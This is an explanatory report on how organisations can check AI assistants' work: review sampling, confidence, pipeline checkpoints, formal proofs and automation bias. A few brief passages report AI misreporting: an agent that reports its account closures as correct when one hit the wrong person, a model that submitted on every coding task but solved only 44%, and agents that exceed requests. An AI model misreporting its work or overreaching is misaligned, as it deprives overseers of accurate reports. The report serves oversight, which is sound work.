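| A random sample, plus anything flagged | Invoice matches that staff can still correct before the payment run |
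| Full review by a person | Changes to a supplier's bank details |

The proposal would also give lighter review to agents that people have already checked extensively in the same field. The design hasn't been tested in a trial, but it's easy to explain to staff and needs no confidence scores.

The main weakness of choosing outputs by their stakes is that high stakes don't make an output more likely to be wrong. A reviewer could spend a week checking important outputs that are all correct while small errors add up elsewhere, such as a £5 mistake repeated on 10,000 invoices, which costs £50,000.

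In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers for review by multiplying the estimated chance of an error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could repair it, then dividing by the resources the check requires. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them with planted errors, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by the chance of error alone selected 142 wrong answers, about 43 of which could be repaired from the available evidence. The combined ranking selected 144, about 102 of them repairable.

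However, the combined ranking left more serious errors unread. In the run that the researchers broke down by error type, it skipped every answer that overstated a claim's scope, because these are hard to repair. The main measure also gave no credit for withdrawing a wrong answer, which most offices could do in a minute. Ranking by ease of repair is sensible when errors are similarly serious, but difficulty of repair is a poor reason to skip a serious error.

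### Sorting by confidence

An assistant's stated confidence is often a weak guide to which outputs need checking, because assistants report high confidence in nearly everything. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, GPT-5-mini, a model from August 2025, decided whether the patient had started a new stage of treatment. It gave 96% of these decisions a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

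The researchers, from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, then simulated clinicians reviewing patients in different orders until no more than 5% of all patients had an uncorrected error.

| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 82% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62% |
| Lowest confidence based on past corrections first | 45% |
| Only patients with errors (impossible in practice) | 30% |

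Even this poor confidence signal was much better than picking at random, but the clinicians' past corrections were better still. The method that uses them counts, for each kind of decision, the reviewed cases *n* and the cases *e* in which clinicians overturned the model. It estimates the chance of error as (*e* + 4π)/(*n* + 4), where π is a starting estimate of that chance. If clinicians overturned three decisions out of six and the starting estimate was 20%, the result is 3.8/10, or 38%. The method works because errors are concentrated in certain kinds of decision. For example, changes that involved a transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors. An accounts office could do much the same in a spreadsheet by counting how often staff correct each kind of item, such as credit notes or part deliveries.

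A real team would have to review a larger percentage of patients than the table shows, because without all the answers it couldn't know when the remaining errors had fallen to 5%. A team relying on the method's running estimate would typically have stopped after reviewing about 56% of patients. With stated confidence, the estimate didn't fall to 5% until the team had reviewed 84%. The simulation also treats the clinicians as always right.

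### How much review financial-document tools need

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured the review burden (the share of output a person must inspect to keep remaining errors below a limit) for six jobs common in regulated finance. The jobs were extracting fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under financial regulations, summarising long filings and comparing terms across several filings. Ahuja tested four AI models on each job in three set-ups and ran each of the 72 configurations three times.

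In the plain set-up, the tool only had to do the work. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document didn't support an answer. The third added self-checking, in which the tool reread its output against the source and corrected it.

Ahuja held each configuration to two standards. To pass the demonstration standard, a configuration had to get one case entirely right once, which is roughly what a committee sees before it approves a project. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed. Only 32 met the production standard, which required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, identical output from identical input, at least 95% of citations pointing to real passages, and a discrimination of at least 0.70. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 weren't accurate enough, and most of those had other faults too.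 The other three failed only because their output changed between runs.

Ahuja measured the review burden by choosing a confidence threshold on half of the cases and applying it to the other half, with errors limited to 1% of items.

| Set-up | Output a person must review | Same figure, with the threshold chosen in hindsight | Configurations that kept within the error limit | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
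| Plain | 100% | 38% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The rule sends 100% of outputs to the reviewer because there are no confidence scores to sort them by. This includes the extracted fields, even though the plain tools made no errors in extracting them. A firm with enough good test results for field extraction could reasonably check only a sample of those fields.

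Asking for citations and confidence halved the reading, a large gain from a change of instructions, but some configurations in this set-up went over the error limit. By the study's own count, self-checking failed to hold the limit four times in 20 and the set-up without it failed three times, a difference that could easily be chance. Ahuja nevertheless describes self-checking as the only set-up that failed. Self-checking also took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and did not detectably improve accuracy, though the share of citations with a real passage behind them rose from 93% to 95%.

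Ahuja is the study's only author and set its production standard, and the samples are small. Four of the six jobs used synthetic documents, so the right answers were known, but the documents were cleaner than real ones. One answer key was still wrong, and correct answers from two models were marked wrong until Ahuja noticed an implausible result. The 49% figure is good evidence that stated confidence can reduce how much reviewers read, but a firm with scanned or inconsistent documents shouldn't expect the same result.

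### Why a threshold chosen with hindsight looks too good

Someone who already knows which answers are wrong can set the confidence threshold just high enough to include every error. If the most confident wrong answer in a batch had a confidence of 83%, reading every answer up to 83% would have covered all the errors. But the next batch may contain a wrong answer at 91%. A team that doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong has to set the threshold higher and read more, or let some errors through.

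Ahuja writes that hindsight understates the burden by roughly 2.7 times, but that ratio comes from the plain set-up, which had no confidence scores on which to set a threshold. In the set-up with citations and confidence, the gap was much smaller, 40% against 49%. With self-checking, the hindsight figure was higher, probably because some of the thresholds chosen in advance were so low that outputs needing review were skipped. If so, part of the apparent reduction in review from self-checking came from overlooking errors.

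Teams are also tempted to relax the threshold when a tool fails its test, because a slightly different one would often have passed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, rules out relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors. Under its rules, if no threshold meets the limits, the tool isn't ready to work without review.

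### Why some checks should be random

A reviewer who checks only high-stakes or low-confidence outputs will miss errors in low-stakes outputs that the assistant is confident about. Suppose an assistant gets every credit note under £100 wrong but reports high confidence in each one. The amounts are too small and the confidence is too high to trigger a review, so nobody checks these notes and the office has no reason to suspect a problem.

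A random sample of the unread outputs can reveal this. In the example at the start of this section, the unread half has ten errors in 500 outputs, a rate of 2%. A random sample of 100 of them will contain about two errors, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% will find one or two. Dividing the number found by the catch rate corrects for the misses. The estimate is still rough, since even a sample of 100 with no errors is consistent with an error rate of nearly 3%.

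Jarmak advises including in the sample the kinds of case where the selection rule is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix of work. Suppose the 500 unread outputs are 450 ordinary invoices and 50 in foreign currencies. The reviewer reads 50 of each and finds one error among the ordinary invoices and ten among the foreign ones. Combining the two samples without weights gives an error rate of 11%. Weighting them gives an estimate of nine errors among all the ordinary invoices and ten among the foreign ones, or 3.8% of the 500.

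Checking only flagged items can't provide such an estimate. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate that staff at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of what their internal agents do, and automated monitors mostly select what those staff see. Reading more of the flagged activity would show how often the flags are false alarms, but not how much the monitors miss.

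*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an AI system that keeps a review of research up to date and uses random audits to check its decisions. At each of three steps, a separate agent draws 30 papers at random and repeats the decisions about them. It agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full-text stage, where the disagreements arose because the auditor couldn't open the papers. With only 30 papers, 90% agreement is consistent with a long-run rate of about 74% to 98%. The auditor is also an AI model, and two models can agree on a wrong answer.

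Random checks find few errors for the time they take. In the 1,000-output example, the reviewer finds between five and six errors per 100 outputs in the least confident half and one or two per 100 in the rest. So reviewers should spend most of their time on outputs with high stakes or low confidence. A reviewer who can read 500 outputs might check the 80 with the highest stakes, the 370 with the lowest confidence among the others, and 50 chosen at random from the rest. If the random 50 contain more errors than expected, the office should raise the confidence threshold or stop skipping the kinds of output where the errors occurred.

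### Where to place checks in a longer process

People can do some of their checking before an assistant starts live work. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a system in which one model answers a question, a stronger model scores the answer, and the first model can revise it for up to ten rounds. Before launch, experts grade a set of answers from a pilot. Statistical tests on these grades then set the minimum score and maximum number of rounds for releasing an answer without review. People handle the other questions.

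Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, using corrected benchmark answers in place of live experts. They set a limit of 5% errors among released answers. With 1,000 graded answers, the system could release answers to only 2.5% of new questions on average. With 5,000, it could release answers to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

The models were the same throughout, so the extra grades only added evidence about which rules to approve. With 5,000 grades, the same rule was approved in 29 of 30 repetitions, and it released an answer only if the answer received a perfect score. With 1,000 grades, there was too little evidence to approve any rule in 27 of 30 repetitions, so every question went to a person. The alternative, releasing answers after several high scores in a row, needed no experts, but it either broke the 5% limit or released answers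 to at most 1.3% of questions.

Five thousand expert grades are a lot to collect in order to hand over a quarter of the work. If grading an answer takes as long as producing one, a firm would need 20,000 further questions to recover the time. The guarantee also holds only while both models stay the same. This approach therefore suits high-volume work with few changes.

Cho and Sun don't compare the steps of a process, such as research, analysis and writing. Checking such a process only once, at the end, takes the least effort. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) make the economic case for this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a person checks only the last of several AI steps, so adding another step requires no extra check but makes the whole sequence less likely to succeed.

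Suppose a job has three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and the assistant repeats any work that fails. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed 86% of the time. Checking only at the end then takes about 12 minutes on average, while checking every step takes about 32. Checking only at the end is faster as long as each step succeeds more than about 58% of the time.

This calculation assumes that early errors are as easy to catch at the end as when they are made, which was not the case in *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026). The study used four agents, with a researcher passing financial data to an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, and planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output. The researcher might report a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, the analyst would calculate a percentage rise from that figure, and the writer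 would explain the rise in confident prose. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims, caught 72% of the wrong figures in the researcher's output but only 51% in the final report.

They also tested an automatic check that compared figures with the source data. Without it, 60.7% of the planted errors survived. Running it at the end reduced this to 58.4%, and running it after each handover reduced it to 16.2%. Most of the benefit came from the check after the first handover, which caught 75.4% of the errors, while all three checks together caught 76.9%.

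The experiment exaggerates the advantage of early checks. All the errors began in the first step, and nobody could correct what the final check found, whereas a human reviewer could send the report back. The models were also old by December 2026. But the drop from 72% to 51% doesn't depend on whether anyone could make corrections. A plausible cause is that a reader of the final report no longer has the original figures to compare it with. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, a later agent left out the corrected figure, so it's worth confirming that a correction reaches the final version.

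A sensible compromise is to check the facts the assistant has gathered before later steps rely on them, and to check again before any irreversible action. Jarmak recommends placing human checks where they can still change the outcome. Once the software has gone live, reviewers can only record what went wrong. If an agent tends to do more than the user asked, the best time to check is when it presents its plan, because correcting finished code may mean starting again.

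## Checking one piece of work, and asking for work that is easy to check

Anyone checking an output needs to know when the check is finished. Karen Feigh, the engineer who compares an assistant to a polished intern, argues in the Kansas Press Association article that verifying something, unlike creating it, has no natural end. A person writing a report generally knows when it is good enough for its purpose, but a person checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. Even after the checker finds an error, somebody has to correct it and then check the correction.

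*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) divides the checking of a scientific paper into six tasks: identifying the main claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the assumptions, confirming that the evidence supports the claims, judging the methods and keeping track of the limitations. Much of this is reconstruction, because the author knew how the claims and evidence fitted together but wrote them up as continuous prose, and every reader has to work out the structure again. If an AI system wrote the text, it may never have worked out such a structure.

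The same work can follow a fixed procedure, whatever the output is:

1. Restate the requirement before reading the output. Write down what the work is for and what it must contain. Someone who reads the output first can easily adopt its interpretation of the task.
2. List the claims or behaviours that must hold, meaning those that would change a decision, lose money or hurt someone if they were wrong.
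3. Find evidence for them that doesn't come from the assistant.
4. Compare the output with the note from the first step and look for what is missing.
5. Stop at a point chosen before the check began.

In the third step, evidence is useful if it would look different had the assistant been wrong. An original document, a bank's own record or a calculation by hand can provide such evidence. The assistant's own explanations and tests may not, because they can contain the same mistakes as its work.

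As in the cost model, the stopping point depends on how much harm an error could do. The rule should also cover what to do after finding an error. For example, a checker could send the work back if any claim on the list is wrong, and check more widely if a minor claim is wrong. After a correction, the checker would recheck the correction and anything that depends on it. If the second version also fails, the checker would do the job by hand. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix took more work, which is a good reason to settle the rule before anyone knows how much work it will cause.

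### A sourced report

Suppose a housing association asks an assistant for a two-page briefing on replacing the gas boilers in 300 flats with heat pumps. Before reading it, the manager writes down two questions: would tenants' bills fall, and what would the whole job cost? The briefing makes 24 factual claims, but its recommendation depends on three: that bills would fall by 20%, that each installation would cost £9,000, and that the building's electricity supply could carry the load.

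The manager opens the source for the first claim and finds the 20% figure, but the study was of houses that previously had electric heaters. It contains no evidence about flats with gas boilers. The £9,000 matches the installer's price list. The briefing gives no source for the third claim, so the manager has to ask the electricity network. The manager also compares the briefing with the second question and finds that it leaves out the cost of new radiators.

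Under the manager's rule, the briefing goes back at this point, and checking the other 21 claims can wait for the new version. The manager then checks seven of them at random. If any of the seven is wrong, the manager checks all 21. The sample has a 73% chance of including at least one wrong claim if three of the 21 are wrong, and a one-in-three chance if only one is. The risk of missing an error is acceptable here because none of these claims affects the decision.

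### A piece of code

A shop has a rule that a manager must approve any refund that takes the total refunded on an order above £500. An assistant writes this function in the programming language Python, with four tests:

```python
def needs_approval(amount, earlier_refunds):
    return amount > 500

assert not needs_approval(499, [])
assert not needs_approval(500, [])
assert needs_approval(501, [])
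assert not needs_approval(100, [50])
```

All four tests pass. The last one includes an earlier refund of £50, so the tests appear to cover earlier refunds. But a reviewer who has restated the rule will want to know what happens when two small refunds add up to more than £500. One more test is enough to find out:

```python
assert needs_approval(300, [300])
```

This test fails because the function compares only the new £300 with the limit, without adding the earlier £300. A dishonest clerk could refund £5,000 on one order in ten payments of £500 without approval. The corrected function compares `amount + sum(earlier_refunds)` with 500, and the reviewer runs all five tests again. For code like this, a reviewer can reasonably stop after one test for each condition in the requirement, plus one on each side of every limit.

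### A spreadsheet analysis

A retailer asks what share of last month's orders arrived late, and the assistant answers 5%, or 47 orders out of 940. The formula is correct, so a reviewer who recalculates the share will get the same answer.

The answer is right only if the spreadsheet also includes every order. The retailer's order system shows 1,000 orders for the month. The assistant had dropped 60 rows with no delivery date, and those orders had never arrived. Counting them as late gives 107 late orders out of 1,000, or 10.7%, more than twice the original figure.

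Accountants call a figure like the 1,000 a control total, because it comes from a separate record that the spreadsheet should match. Comparing it with the spreadsheet takes about a minute. The reviewer could then trace ten random rows back to the delivery records, recalculate one figure by hand, and stop if everything agrees.

### A sequence of actions by an agent

A company asks an agent to close the accounts of 12 people who have left. The agent reports that it has closed 12 accounts, and the administration system also shows 12 closures that day. But a reviewer who checks the closed accounts against the personnel list finds that only 11 belonged to leavers. The other belongs to a current employee with the same name as the twelfth leaver, and that leaver can still log in.

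The reviewer has to confirm that the agent made every requested change and that it changed nothing else. The second check requires a copy of the account list from before the agent started. Some actions, such as an email to the wrong person, leave no trace in the final list, so the reviewer also needs the log of the agent's actions. A sensible rule would be to check only the requested changes and any actions that affect someone outside the company or can't be undone.

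Jarmak recommends starting to check when an agent reports that it has finished, and counting the job as complete only on independently observed evidence. Jarmak describes a comparison of four models on 50 coding tasks. One model submitted work on every attempt, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of attempts.

### What to ask for

A better request would have made each of these checks shorter.

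| Work | What to request | What the checker does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced report | The exact passage behind each important claim, with its page number | Finds the passage in the source and reads the text around it |
| Code | Small changes, each with tests that anyone can run and the requirement they cover | Reads one change at a time and adds missing tests |
| Spreadsheet analysis | Row counts and totals at each stage, and a list of excluded rows | Compares them with the original records |
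| Agent's actions | A plan beforehand, and a record of everything before and after | Approves the plan, then compares the two records |

In the retailer's case, a list of excluded rows would have revealed the 60 missing orders immediately. Quoted passages need more care, because an assistant can invent a quotation or choose a misleading one, but they are still more useful than links alone. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that few people in earlier experiments opened the sources behind an answer.

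Ma proposes that researchers publish each paper with a *blueprint*, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Ma has built a prototype. The author does the extra work once, and each reader has less to reconstruct. An office could get some of the same benefit from a table with one row per claim. The table should stay short, because a 40-page appendix would be another document to check.

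### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Many people ask an assistant to explain its answer, and assistants often do so without being asked. Experiments on these explanations have had mixed results, but explanations mostly help when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with 731 people in five studies. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall when the advice was wrong.

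The highlighted route made no difference on small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. On the largest mazes, it reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, because following a line was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations helped more when they were easier to check, and a highlighted route took less effort to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted less wrong advice when the researchers paid them more for correct answers.

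Fok and Weld reached a similar view from earlier studies. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that they argue explanations rarely improve joint decisions because explanations don't help people verify the answer.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that is closer to office work. In it, 162 members of the public judged AI answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program selected as most relevant, and the third had an explanation from an AI model. The rejection rates in the table are calculated from the paper's averages for accuracy and acceptance.

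| Material for checking | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 40% | 2% |

The explanations saved the most time, but people who relied on them missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy was still 81% with explanations, compared with 86% with the full article, because 70% of the answers were right and could simply be accepted.

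The explanations were especially misleading because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, when they had actually asked that AI to justify the answer. Even so, its explanations sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer. The study is a harsh test of explanations in general, though it fairly represents what happens when a user asks an assistant why its answer is right.

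All three groups were about equally accurate on single facts, such as where a study took place, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations, and probably more accurate than those with the three paragraphs. A checker can therefore reasonably rely on quoted passages for a date or a location, but should open the whole document to check a summary.

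Explanations seem to give little protection against wrong answers to people who can't follow them well enough to test them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a difficult entrance exam, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong ones from 54% to 58%. Giving arguments both for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47%, but each group had only 25 people, so that fall could easily be chance. Asking an assistant for the best case against its own answer takes very little effort, but people who saw both arguments still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

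Explanations did better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%. On visual puzzles, people with explanations corrected only 16.2%, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. In a separate study of 27 people, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made them more confident but no more accurate. Explanations probably worked better on the LSAT because each question contains everything a reader needs to test each step of an argument. With a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, the reader has to match the words to the picture, as with the written directions through the maze.

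Feigh cites another study in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, which seems to contradict the maze results. Both results make sense if an explanation's usefulness depends on how much effort it takes to check. A highlighted route is easy to follow even through a very large maze, whereas the reasoning behind an answer to a hard question is often as difficult as the question. An explanation is therefore most useful when checking it takes much less time than redoing the work.

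### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the extreme case of work that is easy to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no one could have refereed, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

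The computer checks took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain that dozens of people compiled the code and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two other tools confirmed that the proven theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no errors.

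People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines to read, including the statements of a more general version. The hypothesis concerns where a function called zeta equals zero. The Lean statement is that every such point has real part ½, apart from the negative even numbers and a special case at 1. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta is zero at −2.

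Lean lets users state a false theorem as easily as a true one, and Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Users would discover that mistake when every attempted proof failed. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof passes every check.

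Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. A computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most important definitions. A proof may also be correct without anyone understanding it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

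Checking is much slower when people have to follow the argument themselves. AdaBoost is a machine-learning method that repeatedly gives more weight to the training examples it gets wrong. In 2012 researchers asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes using two AI models, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to find a counterexample in about two weeks. Verifying it took more than a month, mainly because the models' write-up had gaps and ambiguities. Asking the models to criticise the solution reduced false claims but didn't catch every error.

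A program could confirm 16 statements in the argument with exact arithmetic. People had to check the rest of the argument, and whether those were the right 16 statements to confirm. Wang added a second version of the program in different software, but both versions follow the same specification, so a mistake in the specification would affect both. To make such a mistake easier to find, Wang's paper pairs each statement with the step of the proof that uses it.

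Wang still thinks the checking took far less work than finding the proof without AI would have. Newer models later helped reduce the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halve the number of regions that needed checking. Asking for a simpler version before starting a long check could therefore save an expert a lot of time. Mathematicians can also now ask for a formal version of their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use.

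A few jobs outside mathematics suit this approach. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, its system for writing rules about who may access what. Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then test whether the real code behaves like the model. This is possible because they can state exactly what Cedar should allow.

Most office work has no such checker because nobody can state exactly what would make it right, and the facts that matter are often outside the document. Ma notes that even science outside mathematics has no equivalent of a formal proof. An exact specification of a good briefing on heat pumps would probably take longer to write than the briefing. A computer could confirm that the briefing's costs add up and that every quoted passage appears in its source, but the manager would still have to decide whether a study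 of houses with electric heaters applies to flats with gas boilers.

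## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps them

Even a good checking procedure depends on the reviewer thinking of what could be wrong. In the refund example, the reviewer had to come up with the test that exposed the defect. In an experiment published in October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often programmers find such defects.

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, for jobs such as billing members and managing a waiting list. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect but passed the checks that participants had to run before handing over the work. In the last two, the code failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent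 questions. The researchers told them beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was close to 4 whether or not they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking if they were sure.

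Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would have worked a little better. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. But a rating is useful only when compared with the same person's usual rating, since people who generally rated themselves highly weren't more thorough than others.

The catch rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one. A different set of six defects could easily have given a very different average. The experiment may also overstate how many defects reviewers normally catch, because two-thirds of the tasks contained one, far more than a user of a good assistant would expect. However, low effort may have reduced the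 catch rate, as one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant.

### Where the checks failed

Very few participants accepted the code without looking further. The researchers traced what happened in all 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks | Defects missed before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | 6 |
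| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.

Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, accounted for 23 of the 43 missed defects, more than any other cause. Even a sensible test could miss the defect. In the billing task, a test with a cancelled charge would have passed, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks the participant had evidence of the defect on the screen and didn't recognise it.

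About 91% of participants went beyond the required checks in both rounds, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They seem to have checked more effectively in the second round rather than more often. There was no comparison group that did the second round without seeing its earlier results, so practice may explain part of the gain.

A visible failure also seemed to affect the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time. This doesn't fully fit their other results. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects when no visible failure had come earlier in the round, so if the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. A correct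 output after a failure might make people unusually trusting, but only six people did those 11 tasks, so the low rate is at least as likely to be due to chance.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can test for it by giving doctors wrong advice about fictional patients.

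*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

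The average understates the effect on the altered cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the three altered ones would be about 28 points. And according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

But automation bias may not account for all of the difference. Correct advice can help a doctor who would have got a case wrong alone, so accuracy would be higher with correct advice than with wrong advice even if the wrong advice misled nobody. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice made doctors less accurate than they would have been alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below what they achieved unaided.

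Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors multiple-choice questions on skin conditions. The doctors recorded their own answers before seeing an answer with citations from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. They judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

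In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. When the doctor thought none of the citations supported the AI, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support it, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. This wasn't a randomised comparison, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, it suggests that asking an assistant for sources and judging them at a glance may not protect people from its errors.

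More suspicion might not have helped these doctors. The study's counts imply that the AI's answer was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer than by reviewing them. They kept a right answer against wrong advice 31 times, but kept a wrong answer against right advice 61 times. Exam questions favour an AI model, and real patients don't come with a list of possible answers. But a reviewer who rejects too many correct outputs can do more harm than one who misses a few errors, and studies that count only missed errors don't measure that harm.

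### When errors become rare

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research showing that people tend to get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Operators of very reliable machines also check them less.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, report an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Misses therefore depend partly on how much evidence people want before they call something abnormal. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such tasks, separates this threshold from the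 ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart.

A majority vote among seven students missed even more of the rare cells than one student did. Voting cancels out errors only when each voter is right more than half the time. Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 study of newly trained airport baggage screeners, who also missed rare targets.

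If the same thing happens to people who review AI output, they will get worse at catching errors as the assistant improves. The table shows how this could affect the review of 1,000 outputs.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 30 |
| 50 | 70% | 15 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | 70% | 3 |
| 10 | 40% | 6 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors and the reviewer catches 70% of them, so 30 escape. If the assistant improves and makes only 50 errors, but the catch rate falls to 40%, 30 still escape. A tenfold improvement is much harder to cancel out, because only ten errors would escape even if the reviewer stopped checking.

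Offices with excellent reviewers have more to lose when catch rates fall. A reviewer who catches 95% of 100 errors lets five through. If the assistant then improves and makes only ten errors, but the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40%, six get through, one more than before.

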